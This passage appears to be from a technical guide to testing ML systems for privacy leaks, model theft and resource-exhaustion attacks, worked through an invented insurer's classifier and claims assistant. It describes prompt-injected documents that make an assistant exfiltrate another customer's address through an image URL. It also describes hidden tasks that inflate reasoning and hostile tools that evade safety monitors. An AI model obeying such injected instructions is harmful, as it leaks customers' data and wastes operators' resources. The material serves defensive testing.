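| Likelihood ratio | 0.96 | 65 |

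The loss is 0.02 for both photographs, so the simple attack gives the same result for both. The likelihood ratio gives strong evidence that the unusual photograph was in the training data, but almost no evidence about whether the ordinary one was.

### Why average accuracy hides leakage

Researchers used to judge these attacks by balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the records are members. Carlini and colleagues recommend the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate instead. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. They compared the two attacks on a classifier of small images:

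| Attack | Balanced accuracy | True positives at 0.1% false positives | True positives at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The attacks have similar balanced accuracy, but only the likelihood-ratio attack could identify members with confidence. Of the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, only 48 per cent were members. The simple attack reached 59 per cent balanced accuracy mostly by recognising non-members, which does little harm to anyone's privacy.

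An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If an attacker can tell with certainty whether one person in 1,000 is a member and has to guess about everyone else, balanced accuracy is about 50.05 per cent. Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It has the same weakness because it includes performance at false-positive rates too high to be useful to an attacker.

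Measuring a low false-positive rate requires many non-members. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, 10,000 non-members yield ten false positives, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. With 1,000 non-members, the result would depend on a single photograph. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent or lower if the sample is large enough.

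How far an attacker can trust a positive guess also depends on how common members are:

Share of positive guesses that are right = *m* × TPR / (*m* × TPR + (1 − *m*) × FPR)

Here *m* is the share of members among the people the attacker checks, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. With a TPR of 5 per cent and an FPR of 0.1 per cent, 98 per cent of positive guesses are right if half the people are members, but only 34 per cent are right if one person in 100 is a member.

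### A membership test of the damage classifier

Suppose the insurer has 20,000 suitable photographs. It trains the damage classifier on a random 10,000 and keeps the rest as non-members, with all photographs from the same claim in the same group. The tester first trains a separate program to tell the two groups apart without using the classifier. If this program does better than chance, the groups differ in some way other than training membership, and the test is invalid.

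The tester then trains 128 reference models, each on a random half of the 20,000 photographs, and runs the likelihood-ratio attack. Outsiders see only grades, so the tester also runs an attack that uses 100 grades per photograph, the budget for this scenario. It submits slightly altered copies and counts how many still get the correct grade, because grades are often more stable for photographs from the training data. For simplicity, suppose each attack's threshold produces exactly ten false positives:

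| Attack | AUC | Members identified, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (separate program) | 0.50 | 10 |
| Loss threshold | 0.59 | 8 |
| 100 grades per photograph | 0.56 | 25 |
| Likelihood ratio, using confidence scores | 0.66 | 500 |

The classifier passes if the insurer allows outsiders a true-positive rate of at most 0.5 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The attack that uses only grades identifies 0.25 per cent of members, with an upper confidence limit of 0.37 per cent. The classifier would fail if the insurer started showing confidence scores to garages.

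The tester should set the thresholds from the reference models, because a real attacker doesn't know which guesses about the target are right. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) found that thresholds set this way often produced more false positives than intended, especially on models that did not overfit, meaning they did not fit their training data much more closely than new data.

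If the insurer deletes the 500 exposed photographs and retrains, the new classifier might expose different customers, because Jebreel and colleagues also found that the records an attack identifies at very low false-positive rates vary greatly between training runs. Reducing overfitting is more promising. On one set of small images, stronger regularisation and more varied training images cut the attack's true-positive rate at 0.1 per cent false positives from 10.3 to 2.7 per cent. Starting from a model already trained on other images cut it to 0.5 per cent. Ordinary accuracy rose from 93.6 to 97.0 per cent, though the pretrained model also used a different network design.

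A model can do well overall even when one group of records is vulnerable to an attack. *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) therefore proposes reporting the largest subset of records on which an attack reaches a chosen level of success. The insurer could check photographs of rare cars this way.

### Why many results on language models were invalid

Researchers who study other companies' language models usually can't keep a set of texts out of training to use as non-members. Many instead used texts published after the model's training data ended. An attack could then appear to detect membership when it was detecting the text's date or topic.

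Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found that simple classifiers that never queried a language model beat the best reported attacks on all eight published datasets tested. In the WikiMIA dataset, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are from 2023 or later. A classifier using only which words appeared identified 94.7 per cent of members at a 5 per cent false positive rate, compared with 43.2 per cent for the best attack. Even a one-month gap between members and non-members left detectable differences, since new terms such as "GPT-4" appeared much more often in research papers from March 2023.

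Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that removing non-members that overlap with the training data can create another difference between members and non-members. They instead used models whose developers had published the training data, its order and copies of the model saved during training. For a copy saved partway through, the texts already used are members and those still to come are non-members. The developers had shuffled the texts, so the two groups should not differ in any other way. As expected, classifiers without access to the model did no better than chance at telling them apart.

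On these fair comparisons, none of six common attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 against Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The standard error was about 0.013, so the test could have missed a small effect. None of the attacks trained reference models, so the result doesn't show that the Pythia models are safe from stronger attacks.

When a tester can't ensure that the groups match, *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) suggests running the same attack on a model trained on entirely different data. Any success on that model must come from differences between the groups, so only the additional success on the target model counts as leakage.

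### What stronger attacks found

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters to test a likelihood-ratio attack. The attack clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model had trained once on a typical amount of data. Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack much more successful. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

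*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) used an even better reference. The researchers repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with extra documents inserted into the data. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert. The developers' original model was a near-perfect reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, except for the inserted documents.

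For new documents inserted once, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false positive rate. A refined score raised the share identified to 8.8 per cent. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. Repeated documents were much easier to detect, and the attack could identify most research papers inserted somewhere between four and eight times. A collection was also easier to detect than a single document. With 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. For the insurer, this suggests that customers whose details appear in many letters are at greater risk than those with a single letter.

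In the position paper *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, Baidoo and Diboo (2026) argue that accuracy and AUC can't show how much a language model has memorised. They want researchers to report several metrics, including the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent or less, and to compare attacks with random guessing and simple baselines. They also recommend taking members and non-members from the same period, and using benchmarks that separate different model designs and stages of training. Most of this advice is sound, though Carlini and colleagues had already argued for evaluating attacks at low false-positive rates in 2021.

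Their proposed composite score is less convincing. It combines five signals, weighted by logistic regression, and averages the result over all members and non-members. This average could hide a few badly exposed people, which is the same fault they find with older metrics. The weights should add up to 1, but those in their example add up to 1.10. The insurer would learn more from the separate results.

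### Extracting text with a known prefix

To test for extraction, the tester gives a language model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. A common version uses 50 tokens (words or parts of words) as the prefix and counts a success if the next 50 match exactly. The model usually picks the most likely token at each step, so the test needs only one run per text.

The standard test can miss text that an attacker would obtain by trying again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example in which the test failed because it always picks the most likely token, and the correct token was only the second most likely at one point. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2 per cent per attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts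 is 1 − (1 − 0.162)^10, or 83 per cent, and 14 attempts are enough to exceed 90 per cent.

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of the whole passage, without running the attempts. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes this measure. The insurer may have to sample repeatedly if its provider doesn't supply probabilities. It should also try prompts without a known prefix, because a customer who wants someone else's letter may not know how it begins.

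Extraction and membership inference can give very different results for the same text. In the 2025 experiments by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that looked most like members really were members, but extracting even the easiest of them with a 90 per cent chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A model that passes an extraction test may therefore still reveal membership. The safeguards around commercial models do not always prevent extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed that some deployed models could still reproduce long passages of copyrighted books in 2025.

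### Memorised or merely common text

A correct continuation doesn't prove that the model memorised a particular document. If a letter begins "We are sorry to hear about your", the assistant may well continue with "recent accident" because insurers often write that. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) makes the same point with "Mary had a little lamb", to which any good language model should assign a higher probability than to a string of unrelated words, even if only the unrelated words were in its training data.

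The tester therefore needs a comparison. They can run the same prefixes on the provider's model from before the insurer tuned it. If only the tuned version completes a letter with the right policy number, the number probably came from the correspondence. They can also keep some letters out of the tuning data and measure how often the assistant completes those correctly. The tester should score names, addresses and policy numbers separately from standard phrases, since a long exact match may contain nothing private.

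### Planted canaries and exposure

Canaries make the comparison cleaner because the tester knows every alternative. *The Secret Sharer* planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in the training data of a small language model. Any other nine-digit number would have been equally likely beforehand, so the tester can rank all the possible numbers by the probability that the trained model gives them. The canary's exposure is:

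Exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

The planted number ranked first out of a billion, which gives an exposure of log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1) = 29.9, the maximum. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number. A rank of 1,000 would have given an exposure of 19.9. If the model memorises nothing, half of all canaries should have an exposure above 1.

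An ordinary user may not see a canary even if its exposure is high. In this example, the canary's first digit was 2, but the most likely digit after the opening words was 0, so picking the most likely digit each time would not have produced the canary. An attacker with a better search method could still find it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) recommends reporting exposure and exact recovery separately.

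The insurer could plant 200 invented claim numbers, called canaries, in the correspondence before tuning the assistant, and leave out 10,000 similar numbers for comparison. Some canaries should appear once and others several times, as real claim numbers do. If the provider doesn't supply probabilities, the insurer can't calculate exposure and will have to count how many canaries it can recover within its budget of 300 chat messages.

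### Model inversion and attribute inference

Carlini and colleagues explain that model inversion reconstructs typical features of a class instead of individual records. For the damage classifier, it might produce a blurred picture of a generic wreck, which identifies nobody. It could do much more harm in a face-recognition system where each class is one person.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to work out the rest. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) classes it as a stronger attack than membership inference because it recovers part of the record. The tester should compare the attacker's guesses with guesses made using a model trained without that person's record. If the attacker can guess a driver's age equally well with either model, the guess comes from general patterns and not from that driver's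 data.

### Differential privacy and what an audit can prove

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. In its basic form, adding or removing any one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise. The guarantee covers every membership attack, but training takes more computing time and the model is usually less accurate. With ε = 1, no attack can have a true-positive rate above 0.27 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. With ε = 8, the factor is 2,981, and the guarantee allows a true-positive rate of almost 100 per cent at the same false-positive rate.

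An audit uses the same rule in reverse. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, gives the bound as:

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

The likelihood-ratio attack on the damage classifier identified 5 per cent of members with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, so ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9, ignoring sampling error. To allow for that error, the tester uses the lower confidence limit for the true-positive rate, 4.58 per cent, and the upper limit for the false-positive rate, 0.184 per cent, which reduces the bound to 3.2. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the same rates would give a bound of 1.9. These calculations assume that the tester fixed the threshold beforehand and that the results for different records are independent. Many practical methods also allow a small extra probability, δ, which the tester must subtract from the true-positive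 rate.

Canaries can provide a bound too. Jagielski shows that ε is at least ln 2 × (median exposure − 1), again before applying confidence limits. A median exposure of 6 gives a bound of 3.5. If the tester planted each canary ten times, the bound for a single record is a tenth of that, 0.35.

An audit is most useful for finding mistakes. If the developers promise ε = 2 and the audit shows that ε is at least 3.2, their proof, their code or the audit itself probably contains an error. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) similarly compares the AUC of an attack on each record with the highest value that the privacy guarantee allows.

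A low bound doesn't prove privacy, because it may only mean that the attack was weak. On the image classifier that Carlini and colleagues attacked, the loss-threshold attack found no members at 0.1 per cent false positives, so it gives no useful bound. The likelihood-ratio attack on the same classifier gives a lower bound on ε of ln 84, or about 4.4. A stronger attack, or a test on more unusual records, might raise the bound. Setting an upper limit on ε requires a correct proof and a correct implementation of the algorithm it covers.

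## Testing whether a system reveals its model, instructions or users' data

Besides its training data, a running system can reveal the model, the operator's instructions and its users' data. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt extraction, leaks from user interactions and the compromise of connected resources as separate threats to generative AI. Different kinds of disclosure also need separate tests because the evidence for them differs. A tester judges the theft of a classifier by how closely the copy behaves like the original, whereas one customer's address appearing in another customer's chat is enough to prove a leak.

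### Copying behaviour and recovering parameters

A competitor can try to copy the damage classifier's behaviour by sending it photographs and training a new model on those photographs and the grades it returns. The copy may have a different architecture and parameters.

Recovering the parameters themselves is more like solving equations. Suppose a simple fraud model multiplies each of five fields by a weight, adds a constant and returns the exact score. It has six unknown numbers, so six well-chosen queries are enough to calculate them. A neural network's parameters are much harder to recover, and a service that returns only a grade leaves out most of the information the calculation needs.

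Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the last layer of several commercial models. This layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. If the internal list has 2,048 numbers, at most 2,048 of the resulting lists of scores can be independent of one another, however large the vocabulary. The researchers collected more lists of scores than that and counted the independent ones to find the length of the internal list. From the same data, they recovered the layer's parameters, apart from a transformation that doesn't affect the outputs. Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models cost under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to hinder the attack, which didn't recover any other layers. Most theft through an interface therefore still involves copying a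 model's behaviour rather than its parameters.

### Accuracy, agreement and query cost

Three numbers describe a copied classifier:

- **Task accuracy** is the share of test photographs that the copy grades correctly.
- **Agreement**, also called fidelity, is the share of test photographs that the copy and the original grade the same way, whether or not the grade is right.
- **Query cost** is the number of grades that the attacker had to collect.

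*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that a copy can't be both fully accurate and in full agreement with the original if the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy must repeat them. A competitor who wants a working product needs an accurate copy, but a fraudster who wants to practise attacks privately needs one that agrees with the original, so that attacks that work on the copy also work on the original.

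In the insurer's scenario, the competitor can collect 60,000 grades in a month. Suppose it also has some labelled photographs of its own. The tester plays the competitor, trains a copy at several budgets and compares each copy with the original on photographs that neither model has seen. The original grades 88 per cent of them correctly, and the invented results are:

| Grades collected | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement | Share of the original's mistakes that the copy repeats |
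|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 76% | 33% |
| 6,000 | 80% | 80% | 42% |
| 20,000 | 83% | 86% | 58% |
| 60,000 | 85% | 90% | 67% |

The first row shows that the competitor's own model already agrees with the insurer's on 76 per cent of photographs, because both are usually right. The 60,000 grades therefore raised agreement by only 14 percentage points, to 90 per cent. The last column distinguishes copying from ordinary accuracy better than agreement does.

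The tester should plot agreement against the number of grades. *SoK* recommends such a curve because a final figure can hide whether the attacker needed ten queries or millions. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines an attack as successful if it reaches agreement *t* within *q* queries, which can serve as a pass-or-fail rule. If the insurer sets *t* at 85 per cent and *q* at 60,000, the classifier fails, because the copy reaches 85 per cent with 20,000 grades or fewer. Cutting the daily limit from 40 photographs per account to ten would limit 50 accounts to a total of 15,000 grades a month, but the competitor could open more accounts.

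The curve depends on how good the tester's attack is. The 2019 paper's methods needed one-sixteenth as many queries as earlier ones to produce an accurate copy. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes attackers who choose each new query from inputs the current copy is uncertain about, and notes that confidence scores reveal more per query than class labels alone. To measure how much showing scores to garages would help an attacker, the tester should run the same attack with and without the scores, keeping everything else the same. A copy can agree with the original on typical photographs but differ on rare ones, so the test set should include some unusual cars.

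### Large-scale copying of language models

For language models, this kind of copying is called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of unauthorised distillation, which it suspected was by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it published no counts. In a memo to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *anthropic accuses chinese ai labs of claude distillation*.

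In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of distillation attacks on its models (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it accused a fourth, Alibaba (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). In September it published a much higher count for Alibaba (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

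| Announced in 2026 | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for all three |
| June | Alibaba (April to June) | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba (May to July) | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would hardly affect them. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns such as near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. The two Alibaba counts differ about fivefold even though they cover overlapping months, so such figures probably depend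 heavily on what the developer detected and attributed. They also measure only the number of exchanges, not how closely the resulting models match Claude.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named six companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies recommended comparing activity across providers and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. Altering answers would be risky for the insurer, because if a detector wrongly flagged an honest garage, the garage would receive wrong grades.

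In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data harvested in such attacks by about 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. The estimate can't include copying that Anthropic failed to detect.

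The insurer can test its own detection by spreading the 60,000 queries over 50 accounts and marking on the agreement curve where someone raised the alarm. If the alarm comes after 3,000 grades and the insurer then blocks all 50 accounts, the rest of the curve matters much less.

### Scoring the disclosure of hidden instructions

An attacker rarely obtains a system prompt word for word. The assistant may paraphrase or translate it, give half of it, or invent rules. An exact-match test would count all of these as failed attacks.

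A better method is to divide the prompt into separate statements, such as "pay claims under 1,500 euros automatically", and to check which of them the attacker has learned. Suppose the claims assistant's prompt contains 20 statements. After 50 messages, the attacker writes down 16 rules, of which 12 are real and four are invented:

- Share of the prompt disclosed = 12 / 20 = 60 per cent
- Share of the attacker's version that is true = 12 / 16 = 75 per cent

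The tester should ask the assistant the same questions with its system prompt removed. If the attacker can guess five of the 12 statements from those answers, because every insurer tells its assistant to be polite and not to give legal advice, only seven came from the prompt. The tester should also mark in advance which statements would do harm if disclosed. Fraudsters could use the payment limit alone to decide how large a claim to file, even though it makes up only 5 per cent of the prompt.

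Operators should assume that their instructions will leak. The model has to read them to answer, every customer can ask about them, and most sessions contain the same text, so a customer who extracts it can share it with others. Standard extraction requests are often enough, as the opening section described. Even an assistant that never repeats its prompt reveals its rules by following them. For example, a customer who submits claims for 1,400 and 1,600 euros and gets only one paid immediately can infer that the limit for immediate payment probably lies between those amounts.

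The consequences of disclosure therefore matter more than the disclosure score. The insurer should give the tester the complete system prompt and have the tester repeat the other attacks. If many more hostile estimates then succeed, the service depends on keeping the prompt secret, which isn't possible. The prompt shouldn't contain passwords or access keys, or a rule such as "show customers only their own records" if nothing else enforces it.

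### The planted-secret test

An assistant can also leak documents that it retrieves, its memory of earlier chats and the results of its tool calls. To test for this, the tester plants unique markers in records that the test user isn't allowed to see, attacks the system, and searches all the output for the markers. Unlike the canaries in the previous section, these go into the live data stores after training, so the model can't have memorised any that appear.

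For the claims assistant, the tester adds 40 invented customers to a copy of the service. Each has a marker in four places: the address, a case note, an uploaded document and an earlier chat (assuming the insurer has given the assistant a memory). That makes 160 forbidden markers. The test user's own records contain four more, which the assistant is allowed to reveal. If the search doesn't find those four when the user asks for them, it is faulty.

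Each marker is a string of 12 random letters and digits, made to look like something such as a reference number. There are 36^12, or nearly 5 billion billion, possible markers, so one is very unlikely to appear by chance. The tester also gives each customer an unusual fact, such as a collision with an ostrich, because an assistant that paraphrases a case note may leave out the marker but still mention the fact.

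The attacks are the 50 hostile estimates, submitted ten times each, against the version with the document filter. In the earlier test, 17 of these estimates made the assistant query another customer's record. The present test follows the data from there, through seven channels:

| Channel | Forbidden markers found | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | 0 | The customer |
| Links and image addresses | 1 | Whoever runs the website in the address |
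| Other data sent to the browser, including error messages | 0 | The customer |
| Details that the assistant puts in tool calls | 3 | The claims database |
| Summaries | 4 | Staff |
| New memory entries | 2 | The assistant, in later chats with the same customer |
| Logs | 22 | Administrators and an outside monitoring company |

The 22 markers are the addresses and case notes of 11 invented customers. The logs contain every marker that was found anywhere else. The chat replies contained no markers, so a tester who read only the replies would have reported no leaks.

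The marker in the image URL is the worst result. The estimate contained instructions for the assistant to show a picture from the garage's website and put the other customer's address in the picture's URL. The customer's browser loaded the picture automatically, which sent the address to the garage without anyone clicking. The assistant had also written the marker backwards, as instructed, so the search has to cover reversed text, common encodings, markers with spaces between the letters and markers split across several messages. Searching for any eight consecutive characters of a marker catches partial leaks with few false alarms.

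The other channels also need follow-up. The tester should start a new chat from the same account to see whether the assistant repeats the two markers in its memory. The four summaries may be harmless if staff can see every claim anyway, but not if the insurer copies their text into letters. The monitoring company may have no right to the 22 markers in the logs.

Testers can also miss a leak because of how logs are stored. OWASP recommends recording each tool call with its arguments, the identity behind it and the resource it reached, as well as the source of each memory entry. It allows operators to summarise or hash the arguments, which protects customers but prevents testers from finding leaked data with a text search. The copy of the system used for the test should therefore keep full logs. Operators can leave some of the invented customer records in the live service after the test. Nobody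 has a legitimate reason to open them, so any access should raise an alarm.

The tester should also run ordinary sessions. Even without an attacker, a faulty cache may give two customers chatting at the same time each other's data.

### Why one confirmed leak is a failure

The leak through the image address happened in one run out of 500, which means that the service has failed, even though an error rate of 0.2 per cent would be excellent for a damage classifier.

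Some classifier errors are unavoidable because a classifier has to estimate something uncertain. A service, however, can determine for certain whether a customer may see a record, and it can do so before the assistant receives anything. A single leak therefore proves that the check is missing or can be bypassed. An attacker can then exploit that flaw repeatedly and choose the victim. If each attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, 1,000 attempts have an 86 per cent chance of at least one success, and the attacker can refine the document between attempts.

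The insurer's earlier criterion, which tolerates one broken estimate in 50, is too lenient for this scenario, where no confirmed leak should be acceptable. A leak is confirmed once the tester has traced the marker from the protected record to someone who isn't allowed to see it, and has ruled out a mistake in the test, such as giving the test user the wrong permissions.

No test can prove a leak rate of zero, but the insurer can avoid relying on the assistant's behaviour by limiting database access to the customer's own claim. Engineers can examine that rule directly. After the change, the tester would repeat all 500 trials and search the same seven channels for the planted markers to check whether the rule holds in practice.

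### Response times and the size of encrypted traffic

In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns a secret from something that accompanies the output, such as its timing or size. Encryption hides the words of a message but usually not its approximate length. If the claims service sent each grade in a separate encrypted message, somebody watching the network could tell "minor", "severe" and "moderate" apart, because they have five, six and eight letters.

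Many chat assistants stream their replies a few tokens at a time. An observer can see the packet sizes and the gaps between them, and can train a classifier to recognise the patterns that go with a topic. Timing can also reveal other customers' activity. Some services save work by storing the processed beginning of a recent prompt. If customers share this store, an attacker who gets an unusually fast reply may be able to infer that someone else has just sent a prompt with the same beginning.

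Two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested the first kind of attack in *Whisper Leak*. They sent 28 language models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. For many models, the area under the precision-recall curve was above 98 per cent, where 100 would be perfect.

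They also estimated how the attack would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. At that frequency, even a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about ten false alarms for every relevant conversation. For many models, the classifier could still find 5 to 20 per cent of the relevant conversations without any false alarms. This estimate is uncertain, because even a classifier that flagged none of 11,000 unrelated questions could have an actual false-positive rate of up to 0.027 per cent, or nearly three false alarms per 10,000 conversations.

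OpenAI responded by adding text of random length to its streamed replies, and Microsoft did the same on its Azure service. Mistral introduced a similar measure, and xAI deployed protections. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, token batching and dummy packets as defences. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

The insurer can run a small version of this test. The tester records the encrypted traffic from several hundred invented chats about injuries and several hundred about scratched paint, trains a classifier on half of each group and tests it on the rest. The tester should record the two groups in mixed order, or the classifier may distinguish them by network speed, which can vary with the time of day, rather than by topic. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the insurer can send each reply in one piece and pad it to one of a few standard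 lengths, although customers would wait longer for the first words. The tester should then repeat the test, because the total time to write each reply may still reveal something about its topic.

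## Testing availability under costly or disruptive inputs

A load test sends a service many requests, usually ordinary ones, and measures how quickly it replies. But the amount of computation a language model needs for a request depends on the request's content. The model generates its reply one token at a time, so a question that leads to a long reply can take far more computation than another question of the same length.

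Suppose the insurer's assistant can produce one million output tokens a minute and a typical request takes 500. A load test would show that it can handle 2,000 requests a minute. An extortionist then finds requests that take 20,000 tokens each. Sending 25 of them a minute would use 500,000 tokens, half the capacity, and sending 50 would use all of it. If customers are sending 1,200 requests a minute, another 25 raise the traffic by only 2 per cent, so an operator who monitors the number of requests would not notice the attack.

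### Inputs that take more computation

Researchers first studied such attacks as a problem of energy. In *Sponge Examples* (2020, revised 2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues looked for normal-sized inputs that make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. Unfamiliar strings of letters require more computation because they split into more tokens than ordinary words, and some inputs require more because they lead to much longer outputs. Some hardware also saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network uses more energy.

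The researchers evolved their inputs by repeatedly combining the ones that took the most energy or time to process. On language tasks, energy use and running time rose by up to about 30 times. Microsoft's Azure translation service normally took about a millisecond to process a text, but one 50-character input took six seconds. On one language task, random text used 13.5 times as much energy as natural text, compared with 26.6 times for the evolved inputs.

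The effect was smaller for image models. The service resizes each photograph, so the insurer's damage classifier does nearly the same calculation every time. The assistant is therefore the more urgent concern. Energy still matters for battery-powered devices and specialised chips. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends the attack to spiking neural networks, which save energy when their neurons are inactive.

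### Longer replies and longer reasoning

Most later attacks on language models try to lengthen the output. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites a finding that energy use and response time grow in proportion to output length. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer.

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid an unrelated problem in a document that the model had to read to answer a user's question. The attack uses indirect prompt injection, but the attacker wants the user to get the right answer so that nobody investigates. Across nine models and three sets of questions, the largest increase in reasoning tokens was 46-fold, from 160 to 7,440 per question for OpenAI's o1 on one set. The model answered every question in that set correctly with and without the attack.

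Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens on every set of questions, but the increase ranged from 6-fold to 46-fold because o1 normally used far fewer tokens on the easy questions. Testers should therefore report the number of tokens as well as the ratio. Newer models weren't necessarily more resistant. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

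Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short, natural-sounding requests that lead to very long reasoning. Qwen3-32B, an open model, used an average of 19,698 tokens on these requests, compared with 1,394 on simple factual questions and 12,662 on competition mathematics problems. An operator who blocked requests that need long reasoning would therefore also block people with hard questions. Two detectors, one for requests and one for replies, together flagged 1.6 per cent of the hostile requests and 1.1 per cent of the mathematics problems.

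### Chains of tool calls

A cap on the length of each reply doesn't limit the total number of tokens an agent can generate during a task, because the cap applies separately to each model call. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, a task that takes 15 calls can still generate 60,000.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested availability with a hostile tool that repeatedly asked the agent for another long, properly formatted call before returning the correct result. They ran 464 queries on six models, capping each reply at 16,384 tokens. Average output rose to between 57,255 and 90,298 tokens per query, and the largest increase was 658-fold, from 87 tokens. Depending on the model and the set of queries, between 76 and 96 per cent of attacked queries produced both the long chain of calls and a correct answer. Safety monitors that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3 per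 cent of attacked queries, because nothing in the exchange was harmful in the usual sense.

These agents ran in a simulator on tasks that needed only one tool, so the exact figures may not apply to a live product. But the results are a good reason to record resource use separately from task success. *Clawdrain* (2026), a study of similar attacks on the OpenClaw agent, notes that evaluations rarely separate resource use from task completion and answer correctness.

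Input tokens can also add up. If a hostile document puts 30,000 tokens into an agent's context and the agent then calls the model ten more times, the model may process those tokens each time, for a total of 300,000 input tokens.

### Contention on shared hardware

A costly request harms other users only if it takes something they need. Liu and colleagues measured this on a server with eight graphics processors that handled one request at a time. They took 100 ordinary questions, replaced up to 10 per cent of them with hostile requests, and repeated the test with four caps on the length of a reply. These are the results with 10 per cent hostile requests:

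| Cap on each reply | Legitimate requests a minute, no attack | Under attack | Fall | Computing time taken by hostile requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 9.65 | 6.90 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8K tokens | 8.69 | 5.73 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16K tokens | 7.89 | 4.36 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32K tokens | 8.52 | 4.28 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

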